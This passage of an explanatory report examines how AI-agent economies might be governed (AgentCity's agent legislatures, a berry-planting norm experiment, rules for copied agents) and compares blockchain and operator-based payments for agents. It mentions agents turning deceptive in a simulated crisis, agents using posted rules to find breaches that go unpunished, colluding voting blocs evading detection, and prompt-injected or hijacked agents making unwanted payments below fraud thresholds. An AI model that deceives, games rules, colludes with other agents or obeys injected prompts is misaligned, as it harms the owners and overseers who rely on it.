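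*Distributional AGI Safety*, by some of the same authors, proposes the sandbox as a safety measure. It argues that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one model, so testing each agent separately could miss what the group can do. Besides the AI judges described earlier, it proposes a controlled market with audits and reputations. Both papers offer designs and arguments but don't report a working economy of this kind, so it is unknown how well a boundary would hold.

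### Agents that make laws and people who judge

Someone still has to make a sandbox's rules, and Ruan and Zhang (2026) propose in *AgentCity* that agents write some of them. They worry that when agents belonging to many owners plan, carry out and evaluate work together, no person can see what the group is doing. To address this, they would separate powers so that agents legislate, ordinary software executes the laws, and people judge.

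People write the founding rules and the procedures, which agents can't change. Agents make laws about particular jobs. For the 500 product descriptions, a law might say that one agent translates, another checks, the total budget is $200 and the deadline is Friday. It would pass through six stages:

1. An agent makes a proposal, which needs at least five sponsors.
2. The agents take a preliminary poll and debate for up to three rounds.
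3. Each agent ranks all the proposals. At least 60% of agents must vote, and each has one vote. The winner is the proposal that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons.
4. Software checks the winner against the founding rules, including the budget limit.
5. A system-provided agent, the Codifier, turns it into a smart contract by filling in a template.
6. Software checks that the contract matches what the agents approved.

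Agents then bid for the work. By default, 60% of a bid's score is for quality, which is the agent's reputation multiplied by how well its skills fit the job, and 40% is for price, measured as the share of the budget saved. Suppose two translation agents with perfectly suited skills bid for a job with a $200 budget. An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 bids $180 and scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so it has to bid less than $60 to win. As on the public registers, honest newcomers have to accept lower prices because cheats can re-register.

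If something goes wrong, a panel of people can freeze an agent, impose a penalty on its owner or amend the founding rules. Ruan and Zhang argue that if each owner has a reason to control their own agent, and most owners are reasonable, the whole economy will serve human purposes.

Ruan and Zhang planned to test this with 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial, that share a limited pool of resources and have to complete 250 tasks. The test would compare an economy without rules, one that relies on prompts, one with contracts, and the full system with incentives and simulated human judges. Halfway through, they would remove 20 of the most reputable agents and add 15 hostile ones. These experiments were still in progress when the paper was published. Ruan and Zhang had run only pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, which provide little evidence of whether the system works. At the default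 settings, the system would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, though they say that people could adjust the settings to close the gap.

An earlier working paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026), applies the separation of powers to firms. It proposes the Agent Enterprise for Enterprise, in which agents operate as legally identifiable businesses. They would work inside protected processors that can prove which software is running, and a "Judicial DAO", a court organised through smart contracts, would hear disputes. The design includes more than sixty governing bodies, derived from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's account of what a society needs to function.

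Ruan follows an imagined cross-border securities settlement through the whole system. The example shows how the parts are supposed to fit together, but not that they would resist an attack or cost less than the losses they prevent. As evidence of the problem, Ruan cites other people's experiments, including a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises. That result is a reason to want stronger institutions, but it isn't evidence that sixty of them would help. The NetX Foundation, where both Ruan and Zhang work, has an interest in the design, which would run on NetX's own blockchain and token.

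### Learning from a posted rule

Written rules help only if agents use them. Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Altared Environments* with 16 agents that learned by trial and error in a simple game of planting and eating berries of three colours. Half the agents preferred red and half preferred green, and each got two points for eating a berry of its preferred colour and one for any other. Berries ripened fastest when nearly all were the same colour, so the group did best by settling on one colour. But planting earned nothing, which tempted agents to eat what others had planted.

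Agents could also punish one another, at a cost of ten points to the target. The researchers compared three versions of the game:

| Version | What the punisher received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free punishment | Nothing, whoever the target was | The agents never settled on a colour. |
| Hidden rule | A net 10 points for punishing an agent not marked red, and a loss of 10 for punishing a red one | Over 95% of berries were one colour, but some agents still planted other colours or nothing. |
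| Posted rule | The same payments, plus an "altar" on the map that displayed the approved colour | Over 95% of berries were one colour, more agents planted red, and total rewards were highest. |

An agent's marking showed the colour it had last planted, and an agent that ate without planting could lose its marking. The totals exclude what agents earned or lost by punishing others, so the altar's advantage didn't come from rewards for punishing. Agents with an altar also punished rule-breakers more and more as training went on, while those with a hidden rule largely stopped punishing them.

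Because the payments were the same whether the rule was posted or hidden, comparing the two conditions isolates the benefit of being able to read the rule. But the experiment gives no reason to expect agents to enforce a rule for free, since a correct punishment earned as much as ten ordinary berries. In a real market, somebody would have to fund that reward. The altar also showed only one rule, which never changed and always matched the payments. The agents didn't have to choose between rival authorities or interpret a vague text.

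Sarkar, Muresanu and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, designed language-model agents that learn the norms of their surroundings. *NormGym* (2026) tests agents on 50 norms about access, procedure, coordination and resource sharing. An agent new to the group has to work out the norm from how others behave and whom they punish.

Posting a rule can let agents learn it with fewer violations. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell point out that if agents can learn a rule only by breaking it, even a perfect learner will break some rules. They also distinguish competence (the ability to predict and avoid penalties) from compliance (following the rules even when nobody will notice a breach). The berry game rewarded competence, but an agent with that skill alone might use the posted rules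 to work out which breaches would go unpunished.

### One copied skill under three sets of rules

Roles, courts and votes come from human institutions, which rest on the assumption that each participant is a separate person who takes time to learn a skill. AI agents can copy a skill almost instantly. In *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, Gurney and Morstatter (2026) ask whether human institutions are the right template for such agents. They simulated a market in which eight customers posted 64 route-planning tasks, with payment set aside in advance. Sixteen providers each had one exact copy of their planning software, and all the software shared four computing slots. Gurney and Morstatter ran the same tasks under three sets of rules.

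| How the rules treat a copy | Who has to do the task | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a new supplier | The copy | The copy | 40 |
| As licensed capacity | A temporary worker with no account, which disappears after the task | The original provider | 24, plus 64 temporary workers |
| As a successor | The original and the copy jointly | Whichever does the work | 40 |

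Under all three, the software completed every task at the same time and by the same route, and only the rights and duties differed. A successor took on its original's standing commitments but not its money. Gurney and Morstatter searched areas such as licensing, agency and the division of companies and found no complete human equivalent of this arrangement, though they don't claim to have proved that none exists.

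No task failed in the simulation, so it couldn't show which rules work best when a task fails. The providers also began with no money, so it made no difference that successors inherited none. Gurney and Morstatter state that their results are not evidence about efficiency, incentives or realism.

The differences would matter if the translation firm copied its agent and the copy ruined an order. If the copy is a new supplier, the wholesaler has a claim against a business that may own nothing. If it is licensed capacity, the duty lies with a temporary worker that has no account, while the original provider collects the payments. A careful wholesaler would want that provider to guarantee the work. If the copy is a successor, the original still owes the translations, which is better for the wholesaler, but the original then has to answer for copies it may not control.

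Human institutions may therefore be a reasonable starting point, but designers have to decide questions that were once settled by the facts of human life, such as whether a copy of an agent counts as a new individual. Gurney and Morstatter allow that a wider search might keep leading back to familiar arrangements, which would suggest that these arrangements do more than accommodate human limitations.

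### Who writes the rules

In the auction house, the operator writes the rules, and traders who dislike them can go to another auction house, if one exists. AgentCity gives agents a vote, but only on how to divide up and pay for work. Agents can't change the voting rules or how the system judges them. People keep the more important powers, and those who set up the system start with most of these powers.

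Ruan and Zhang want agents to legislate partly because of the political economist Elinor Ostrom's research on shared resources such as fisheries. In experiments by Ostrom and colleagues, groups achieved 37% of the possible gain without communication and 97 to 100% when they could talk repeatedly and impose their own penalties. People also complied better with rules they had chosen than with identical rules set by someone else.

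It isn't clear whether this applies to language models, and AgentCity's planned experiment won't resolve the question. The experiment compares agents that write their own laws, which contracts enforce, with agents that only receive prompts. If the first group complies more, that may be because the software blocks breaches, not because the agents wrote the laws. A fair test would give both groups the same enforcement and let only one group choose its rules.

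Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell would instead rely on people, with bodies such as citizens' assemblies, expert panels and juries writing standards for agents and answering questions that come up during the agents' work. If a local politician urged the wholesaler's agent to drop a supplier who opposed her re-election, the agent could ask a service run by the wholesaler's trade association, which would reply that members don't choose suppliers under political pressure. For an unclear case, the service could ask a jury or predict what a jury would say. Trade associations and governments could each run such a service for matters under their authority.

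This gives the rules a better claim to represent the people they affect. But a jury takes longer to decide than an agent takes to make a purchase, so most answers would have to be predictions of what a jury would decide, and someone would have to check those predictions against real juries. Nobody has built the system yet, and the essay doesn't say what should happen if two bodies give an agent conflicting answers.

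### Agents that stay outside

A governor controls only the agents that connect through it. A translation agent can avoid AgentCity's penalties by skipping registration and selling directly to the wholesaler by email, and none of these designs can stop that by itself.

These institutions can make it expensive for agents to stay outside them. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want agents to refuse to deal with firms that break the law, as merchants have long refused to trade with known cheats. Suppose a registered translation agent earns $20 on each order, while an unregistered one earns $25 because it doesn't pay for a bond or checks. If more than a fifth of buyers refuse to deal with the unregistered agent, it would earn more by registering.

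Buyers have a reason not to refuse an unregistered agent. If it offers $2 off, each buyer gains by accepting, while the damage to the scheme falls on everybody. The berry game avoided this problem by rewarding each correct punishment. In a market, the buyers' own agents might have to refuse business from any of their number that deals with outsiders, or a government might make refusal compulsory. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell compare compulsory refusal to the rules that make banks turn away companies that haven't registered properly. Such a law reaches only buyers in its own country, but they may be the customers the outsider wants most.

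### Capturing the vote and the court

Giving each agent one vote gives owners a reason to make more agents. If 200 agents are registered in AgentCity and only the required 120 vote, an owner with 61 agents can pass any proposal that meets the founding rules. Each agent needs a stake, but the owner gets it back if nobody penalises the agent. A provider with 16 copies would have 17 votes if the rules treated each copy as a new supplier, but only one if they treated the copies as licensed capacity. AgentCity records who owns each agent, so it could allow one vote per owner. As with ratings, though, an owner could get around this by setting up more companies.

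Copies can also evade AgentCity's limit on how concentrated work can become. With 15 or more agents, the limit prevents any single agent from taking more than about 63% of the tasks. If the system counts agents rather than owners, an owner with three agents could get all the work without breaching the limit by having each take a third of the tasks.

The software tries to catch voting blocs by looking for agents that rank proposals in suspiciously similar ways. This works best when ballots are long. Five proposals can be ranked in only 120 ways, so if 200 agents ranked them at random, about three groups of five or more would submit identical ballots. Agents that run on the same model would agree far more often without colluding, just as the AI judges in Kota's study made the same mistakes. A real bloc can avoid detection by varying its ballots slightly or coordinating only when a vote matters.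 Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that such a bloc might never be found, and their planned experiment tests only the easiest case, five agents with identical ballots. They also cite a theorem that every deterministic voting rule except dictatorship is open to strategic voting, and claim only that their system makes capture harder.

The court could also be captured through bribery. Its members lock up stakes that together equal the value of the project they oversee, so on a $10,000 project, each member of a panel of five stakes $2,000. Ruan and Zhang reason that bribing four members would cost at least $8,000, because each would want compensation for risking their stake, and they call this economically irrational. But a briber who paid $8,000 and could take the whole $10,000 would still gain $2,000.

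The bribe could also be much smaller. Taking away a member's stake requires four out of five votes, so two corrupt members can block it. If they expect to keep their stakes, the bribe doesn't have to compensate for that loss. The deterrent would then depend on Ruan and Zhang's separate watchdog mechanism and on whoever operates it.

Ruan and Zhang also assume that the system's own clerks, including the Codifier and the agent that organises debates, are trustworthy. An attacker who controlled these clerks could influence what reaches the ballot and how the result becomes code, although the final software check should catch a contract that differs from the approved proposal. They concede that nothing in the design protects honest participants if most of the voting agents are hostile and the human panel has been corrupted, since the agents would pass harmful laws and the software would carry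 them out.

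## Whether agents need a public blockchain or a trusted operator

The fish-market auction house runs its rules on its own computers, while AgentCity would put its agents' laws into smart contracts. Many rules could run in either place. For example, the translation escrow pays the seller $180 if the buyer approves the work by the end of Friday and otherwise returns the money. A bank, an online marketplace, or a smart contract on a public blockchain could apply this rule. It could also run on attested hardware, like the Airlock in the travel contract, which produces a signed report of the program it is running.

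In an ordinary week, the two firms would get the same result from all four. The four differ when somebody wants to block, undo or complain about a payment.

| | Bank | Marketplace or payment platform | Attested hardware | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the $180 | The bank | The platform or its bank | Whichever bank or blockchain keeps the account that the hardware controls | The program holds the tokens, and the stablecoin's issuer holds the dollars behind them. |
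| Who can block a payment | The bank, or a government that orders it to | The platform, under its own terms | The machine's owner, by switching it off | Usually no single computer on the network, but the issuer can freeze the tokens |
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | Often | Often | Only if the program or the underlying account allows it | Only if the program allows it |
| Who can see the deal | The bank | The platform | Possibly not even the machine's owner | Anyone, unless the parties add special cryptography |
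| Cost of a small payment | High if each payment carries a fixed fee | Low if the platform adds up many payments | The cost of the machine, plus the account's fees | A fraction of a cent on the cheapest networks |
| Speed | Quick approval, but the payment may stay reversible for months | Immediate between two accounts on the platform | Depends on the account | About a second on fast networks |
| Identity checks | Before the account opens | Usually before the account opens | Depends on the account | None for an address, but exchanges check whoever buys or sells tokens for dollars |
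| Who answers for failure | The bank | The platform, often up to a limit | The machine's owner, if its contract says so | The issuer or exchange for its own part, and often nobody for the network |

The hardware needs one of the other three to hold the money. Allen and colleagues add that its users have to trust the manufacturer not to have kept a copy of the secret key, and that attackers may still find a way in. The hardware can make a bank or platform more trustworthy, but the firms still have to choose between an operator and a blockchain.

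### Why some traders want a ledger that nobody owns

Suppose the wholesaler proposes to use a marketplace that belongs to its parent company. The translation firm might worry that the marketplace will side with the wholesaler in a dispute. If a well-written smart contract holds the money instead, neither firm nor its affiliates can release it early. Both firms' agents can read the contract's code before they agree to use it, and can look up every payment the contract has already made. The translation firm can also open an account on the blockchain in seconds, even if no foreign bank would accept it as a customer.

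Supporters make the same argument about ordinary purchases of data. To use a paid data service, according to Webeconomia's *Pagamenti agentici* (2026), an agent's owner normally has to open an account, pass an identity check, buy credits, look after an access key and then pay. With x402, the agent receives a price, pays it and gets the data. Allen and colleagues also say that blockchains are neutral, because the network treats a payment from an agent like one from a person, and that they stay available under attack. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, though some other blockchains have had several.

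Lower fees are another advantage of public blockchains. OpenZeppelin (2026) puts the minimum fee on a card payment at about 30 cents. Dune, a company that publishes blockchain data, reports a median fee of about $0.0004 on the Solana blockchain. If the wholesaler's agent makes 1,000 database queries at one cent each and pays for them separately, fees would add about $300 to the $10 purchase by card, compared with about 40 cents on Solana.

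But a sensible operator would add up the 1,000 queries and charge the card $10 once, for a fee of about 30 cents. This works if the agent buys all 1,000 queries from one seller, or if all its sellers use the same platform. A blockchain therefore saves the most money when an agent makes single tiny purchases from many sellers that don't share an operator.

The claim that nobody else controls the money is also overstated. The wholesaler can't take back the tokens in escrow, but their issuer can freeze them, and Allen and colleagues point out that large banks hold the reserves behind stablecoins. Much of the activity also depends on one company's network. Webeconomia puts about 95% of x402's volume on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase developed, but dollar figures for 17 August 2026 in the newsletter Cryptopolitan (2026) put Base's share closer to half.

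Identity checks return when the money leaves the blockchain. In 2013 guidance, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit classed businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. Allen and colleagues explain that financial regulation has therefore applied mainly where people convert between tokens and ordinary money. The translation firm can receive 180 tokens without giving its name, but will usually have to identify itself to convert them into euros.

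Some supporters also cite what AI models say they prefer. In a study by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 36 models chose a form of money in 9,072 made-up situations. Asianet Newsable's *Why BlackRock Thinks AI Agents Could Run On Stablecoins And Bitcoin* reports that they chose bitcoin 48.3% of the time and stablecoins 33.2%. The share for bitcoin ranged from 18.3% to 91.3% across model families. The asset manager BlackRock used the study to argue for crypto payments, but acknowledged that the study didn't observe agents' actual behaviour. The wholesaler also has no reason to base its choice of where to keep its money on its agent's preference.

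### What a company can do that a ledger can't

Suppose the wholesaler's agent misplaces a decimal point and sends $1,800 instead of $180. A bank might notice the unusual payment and hold it. If the money has already gone, the bank may be able to recover it, and a marketplace can suspend a seller who refuses to return it. Allen and colleagues note that decentralised systems have no such party, while a reputation record can only warn the next buyer. An operator is also a company that the wholesaler can take to court.

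Suppose an operator charges 3% of the order, or $5.40, for this protection, while a blockchain payment costs less than a cent. If the buyer always gets the full price back through the operator when an order goes wrong, and gets nothing back without the operator, the fee is worth paying when more than 3% of orders go wrong. For a one-cent query, a 30-cent fee is never worth paying, because the buyer would lose less if every query failed.

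Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which presents research Visa commissioned from the data company Artemis, makes a similar distinction. Visa considers cards suitable for "macro commerce", such as booking a flight for a person, and stablecoins suitable for "micro commerce", in which software pays other software a few cents for data or computing time. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, proposes much the same division, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*. Both companies have an interest in keeping their part of the market, but a comparison of fees supports the division.

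Card companies and blockchain companies are building parts of the same systems. The payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo built MPP, which can settle payments on a blockchain or in ordinary currency. MPP lets an agent approve a spending limit at the start of a session and then make many small payments within it, without recording each one on a blockchain, as Dune describes. Visa contributed a version for cards. Its own system for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce, uses Visa's existing authorisation and fraud checks for card purchases. In October 2026, Mastercard opened its own interfaces for payments between machines to a first group of developers, after pilots with six firms (Hunt (2026), in *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments following pilots with Coinbase*).

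Visa admits that operators haven't worked out how to handle agents' mistakes. If a malicious prompt makes an agent buy the wrong thing, it isn't clear whether the user, the platform that ran the agent, the model's developer or the merchant should pay. Card dispute rules are designed for single, identifiable orders made at human speed. Visa says there is no settled way to undo a payment when agents make thousands an hour and pay other agents in turn.

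Existing fraud controls may also miss small payments. If a bank reviews only payments above $500, a hijacked agent could lose $500 in 50,000 one-cent payments without triggering a review. Hodge (2026) makes this point in *Who's Actually Paying?*, written for TRM Labs, a company that analyses blockchain payments. Agents' payments are too small to reach nearly any limit on value, but there are enough of them to exceed nearly every limit on the number of payments. The bank would have to add a limit on total spending, which a smart contract could apply just as well.

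### The missing comparison

Allen and colleagues conclude that the crypto industry still has to show that blockchains serve agents better than centralised payment systems do. They see promise in low fees and in accounts that don't need a human owner, but they want the industry to measure these benefits, because most projects have shown only that agents can make payments on a blockchain. The survey received funding from industry partners of a blockchain research initiative, and one of its editors, Ari Juels, is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs. People with such ties might be expected to judge blockchains generously, so their criticism is more persuasive.

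A crypto wallet doesn't make an agent autonomous, according to the survey's chapter on common misconceptions. Allen and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the word. An AI agent is autonomous if it can act on what it perceives and learns, while people call a smart contract autonomous because it is hard to tamper with or shut down. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy, because it doesn't make the model more capable and the operator can still switch off the agent's server. A wallet does let an agent make payments automatically, but so does a bank's software.

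Recording a model's answers on a blockchain doesn't make them trustworthy. As with an oracle's report, the ledger stores a wrong answer as securely as a right one. The entry also doesn't prove that the named model gave the answer.

Allen and colleagues also question the claim that decentralised computing is always cheaper. Renting a processor from a stranger may cost less per hour than renting from a large cloud company, but slow connections between machines can make the whole job more expensive. Similarly, a network fee of $0.0004 is only part of the cost of paying by blockchain, which also includes converting dollars into tokens and unrecoverable losses.

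Researchers could make the comparison that Allen and colleagues want by having agents make the same 1,000 purchases through x402 and through a prepaid account with an operator. They could then add up each system's fees, its losses from errors and fraud, and the good purchases it blocked. The nearest comparison so far is the Recourse simulation, in which escrow run by one company compensated victims exactly as well as the blockchain version.

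### What agents buy through x402

Supporters often cite the number of x402 payments in place of such a test. The published totals cover different things, so they look contradictory.

| Who counted | Period | What the count covers | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa and Artemis | May 2025 to 21 April 2026 | x402, mostly on Base, Solana and Polygon, after removing identified fake trades and tests | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
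| Keyrock, cited by OpenZeppelin | May 2025 to April 2026 | Payments it attributes to AI agents on blockchains | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| TRM Labs | May 2025 to early September 2026 | x402 on Base, Solana and Polygon, through known payment services | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |
| Chainalysis | May 2025 to September 2026 | x402 on Base only | 138.5 million | Not reported with the count | – |

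The Chainalysis count comes from *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026). Although it covers a few more weeks than TRM's count, it is about 60 million lower, most likely because TRM also included Solana and Polygon. The two companies may also identify x402 payments differently, so the 60 million gap isn't a reliable estimate of activity on those two networks.

Visa's total is lower because it ends in April and leaves out the activity that Artemis identified as fake or as tests. Keyrock's total is $20 million higher than TRM's even though it ends about four months earlier, so it must include payments that TRM left out, perhaps on other networks or through other protocols. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports 75 million payments worth $24 million for July alone, which looks wrong because it would be almost half of the value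 that TRM found in 16 months.

Visa also states that the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give 14 cents for x402. For MPP, $25,000 over about 115,000 payments in its first weeks gives 22 cents. Visa may have meant the typical payment, which is much smaller. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, a Turkish report on the Chainalysis study, says that more than 87% of payments were between a hundredth of a cent and ten cents. Yet Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Shares Insights on Agentic Payments Reaching Key Milestone*, which covers an earlier Chainalysis study, reports that payments of $1 or more made up 95% of the value by early 2026. Both figures can be correct. If 99 payments are for one cent each and one is for $25, the average is 26 cents and the $25 payment makes up 96% of the value.

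### Why a payment count doesn't measure trade between agents

The count includes many speculative purchases. Late in 2025, people who wanted a new token called PING had to buy it through x402, and the number of payments rose sharply. By February 2026, x402 transactions had fallen by more than 92%, according to Hoang (2026), who cites Artemis. In June, Chainalysis said it was still unclear whether the activity reflected lasting adoption or just a new group of users (BTC-ECHO's *100 Millionen KI-Transaktionen*).

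Hodge tried to separate real purchases from the rest by removing three kinds of payment:

- payments from an address to itself
- bulk payments that came from only one or two payers
- payments to sellers with fewer than ten different buyers

This left $25.62 million, a little under half of the total. But an ordinary script that buys a weather forecast every hour leaves the same record as an AI agent, so Hodge applied two more tests. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter test also required activity over several months, and either an entry in the ERC-8004 register or payments to more than one seller.

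On the looser test, 7.5% of the remaining value, or about $1.9 million, looked like agents' spending. On the stricter test, 0.6% did, or about $154,000. Hodge also estimates that agents spent roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month in 2026. At that rate, they would have spent between $80,000 and $176,000 in 16 months, a range that includes the stricter test's total but is far below the looser test's.

These two percentages are rough, and the true share could lie outside them. An agent that buys the same five-cent address check every day looks like a script, as Hodge acknowledges. The wholesaler's agent would fail both tests if it paid for the $100 dataset and the $180 translations through x402, because its average payment would be above a dollar. The tests may therefore miss the most valuable trade between agents. They could also count some scripts as agents, since a script that buys things at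 varying prices could pass the looser test. However, TRM's estimates would have to be too low by a very large factor for agents to account for most of the $52.7 million.

Even a correct count of agents' payments wouldn't show how much they trade with one another. When the wholesaler's agent pays a company for a database query, it may be the only agent involved. The number of payments also depends on how the seller charges. The agent could spend $100 in one payment for a dataset or in 10,000 payments for one-cent queries. If it made the same queries in an MPP session, the blockchain would show only a few entries for opening, settling and closing the session. Dune's *Agentic payments* explains that the use in between is metered elsewhere. The count can therefore rise because purchases are smaller or fall because more sellers use sessions.

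Repeat use is more informative. Among wallets that had made payments on at least two different days, Chainalysis found that 70.6% of those first funded in the third quarter of 2025 received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. wallstreetONLINE's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab* adds that the median time between funding a wallet and its first x402 payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. More people now seem to fund wallets for a particular job, though the owner of a script would also refill its wallet.

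The mix of purchases has also changed. Hodge found that speculation dominated in late 2025, apart from a burst of payments to one AI service. In the first half of 2026, most of the money went through a single payment contract, and in the middle of the year AI services returned through a payment router. Because so few sellers and services account for most of the value, just one opening or closing can change the monthly totals.

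### Where a shared ledger helps

The eight functions in the first purchase differ in how much they gain from a blockchain.

| Function | What a shared ledger adds | What somebody else has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | It can hold the money when the two sides have no operator they both trust. | A sound stablecoin, and a way to turn it into ordinary money |
| Record | Neither side can quietly change the history. | True information to put in it |
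| Authority to deal | It can show every seller how much of a mandate the agent has already used. | The principal's signature, which works without a ledger |
| A known counterparty | It can stop a register's owner from secretly altering entries. | Someone who checks which firm is behind the agent |
| Agreed terms | It can show that a text existed on a certain date. | The text itself and an agreed meaning |
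| Proof of performance | It can confirm the delivery of tokens, but not of translations. | Tests, signed statements or a judge |
| A forum for disputes | It can hold the disputed money and pay the winner. | People or software to decide, and a court for what the program can't reach |
| A way to halt the deal | Nothing, and it makes stopping harder unless the designers include a pause key. | Someone whom both sides trust with the key |

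A shared ledger helps with mandates only when sellers use different payment companies. If every payment goes through the wholesaler's bank, the bank can keep the running total itself. Otherwise, a shared ledger can stop an agent from using one mandate twice, if the companies record each order there before accepting it. Like the public ratings, these entries would reveal the wholesaler's purchases to competitors unless the companies hid the details.

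If the two firms were in the same country, an escrow company that both could sue would probably be the better choice for the translation order. It could extend the deadline after a power cut, and it would know whom to call about a suspicious payment. A blockchain would be more useful if the translation firm were in a country whose banks the wholesaler's bank refuses to deal with. The two agents could then complete a sale that no operator would handle, provided the sale was legal and the translation firm could find someone to exchange its 180 tokens for local currency.
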